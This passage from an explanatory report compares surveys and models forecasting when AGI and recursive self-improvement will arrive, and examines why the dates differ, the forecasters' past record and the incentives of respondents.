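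A later and much smaller survey suggests that many researchers separate the two questions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough.

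In the sample, 66% think AGI already exists or is at most five years away, and 52% doubt that current methods are enough to reach it. These figures add up to 118%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 18% hold both views. Doubting current methods therefore doesn't commit someone to a late date.

The Cybernews researchers also disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which the survey defined as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% thought this already existed, 21% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. With 103 respondents, chance could shift any of these figures by eight or ten points, and the people who chose to answer may not be typical.

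### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

AI Impacts repeated its largest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

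*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a different and very demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey asked for the probability that most members of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then for the year, assuming that it happens. The median expert gave 80% and 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events, gave 80% and 2047.

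The experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it happens before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8, to account for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century that AGI has arrived, lowers these figures to 20%, 40% and 60%. On this rough calculation, which treats the medians as one person's forecast, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057, not in 2050 as people sometimes say.

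The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a model rather than a survey to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People could still choose all the research goals at that point, so this milestone is about automating one kind of work. A later milestone, superintelligence, requires AI to be much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

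Between these milestones, the model assumes that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The size of the assumed speed-up can shift the forecast by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. Because the model includes a feedback loop from the start, its early dates show what follows if improvements compound and are not separate evidence that they will.

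| Who gave the forecast | When | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | even odds by 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | every occupation can be automated | even odds by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
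| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | an intelligence explosion | 2027 |

### Why the dates differ so much

The first two rows of the table come from the same survey, but their dates are 56 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it should be possible to automate every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't fully understand the gap, and the 2023 results had a similar gap of 69 years. If a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, none of these dates deserves much confidence.

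The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI also sets a higher bar than most. A system could surpass nearly every professional in 99 occupations out of 100, or even automate all of AI research, and still not qualify. The experts' date of 2050 is therefore compatible with AI research accelerating much earlier. But the experts disagree with Kokotajlo about what would happen next. He expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, while they give AGI only about a one-in-five chance by 2039.

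Predicting what a panel will say adds another complication. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question from the same institute, which asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several scenarios. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of very rapid progress should expect nearly all panelists to choose that scenario if it happens, and almost none if it doesn't. The most likely share is therefore close to zero, not 30%. The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability. But it asks for the probability of a majority opinion, which could form years after the first qualifying system if the panel argues about it as much as researchers argue about AGI now.

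The results also depend on who answers. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less, so their staff are probably under-represented in its surveys.

The dates of the surveys may matter even more. AAAI and AI Impacts collected their answers before coding agents could do hours of work unaided, and around the time METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. AI Impacts' results were 21 months old when it published them. They are a good record of what researchers thought in 2024, but they can't show how the same people would react to 2026 systems.

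### The forecasters' record

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute have repeatedly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Earlier work by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

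The 33% is less impressive than it looks. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before.

Experts in the 2026 survey forecast AI's 80% horizon on METR's benchmark, which is the length of the longest tasks it can complete with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030. If the 80% horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR found the 50% horizon has done since 2023, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months.

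Forecasters' record of underestimating AI comes from tests that computers can score, so it may not justify moving the panel's AGI date earlier. Work that also depends on people can speed up much less, as Demirer and colleagues found with software releases. Forecasters could badly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be roughly right about when AI will outperform professionals in every office job.

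AGI forecasts have no comparable record because nobody can yet check them, but we can see how often forecasters change their minds. The forecast year in the AI Impacts surveys went from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Kokotajlo's median moved later, from 2027 at the start of 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, before he returned to 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and finds that every group has shortened its estimates, but that none seems especially reliable.

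### What respondents have to gain

Pachocki and Clark work for companies that can raise more money if investors believe their systems will soon do AI research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of a series of interviews about AI risk to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, so agreement among their staff is weaker evidence than agreement among people chosen at random.

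Academics have incentives too. One of them told Field and colleagues that if you don't criticise, people assume you don't know enough. Another participant said that raising the subject in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said they had watched objections to rapid progress fail one after another, and they see new models before anyone else does. An interest in a conclusion is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the conclusion false. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the same paper as Pachocki and Clark, list only universities and non-profit institutes as their affiliations. The paper also calls for mandatory reporting and ways to slow automated research, which the companies might find costly.

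The alarm in late 2026 comes from few independent sources. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world of nonprofits whose members know one another, and says their most influential new evidence is METR's November report on Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but even in this community most people expect such extreme risks to be years away. Outsiders can't check the evidence Anthropic withheld, and METR needs the company's cooperation to do this kind of work. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.
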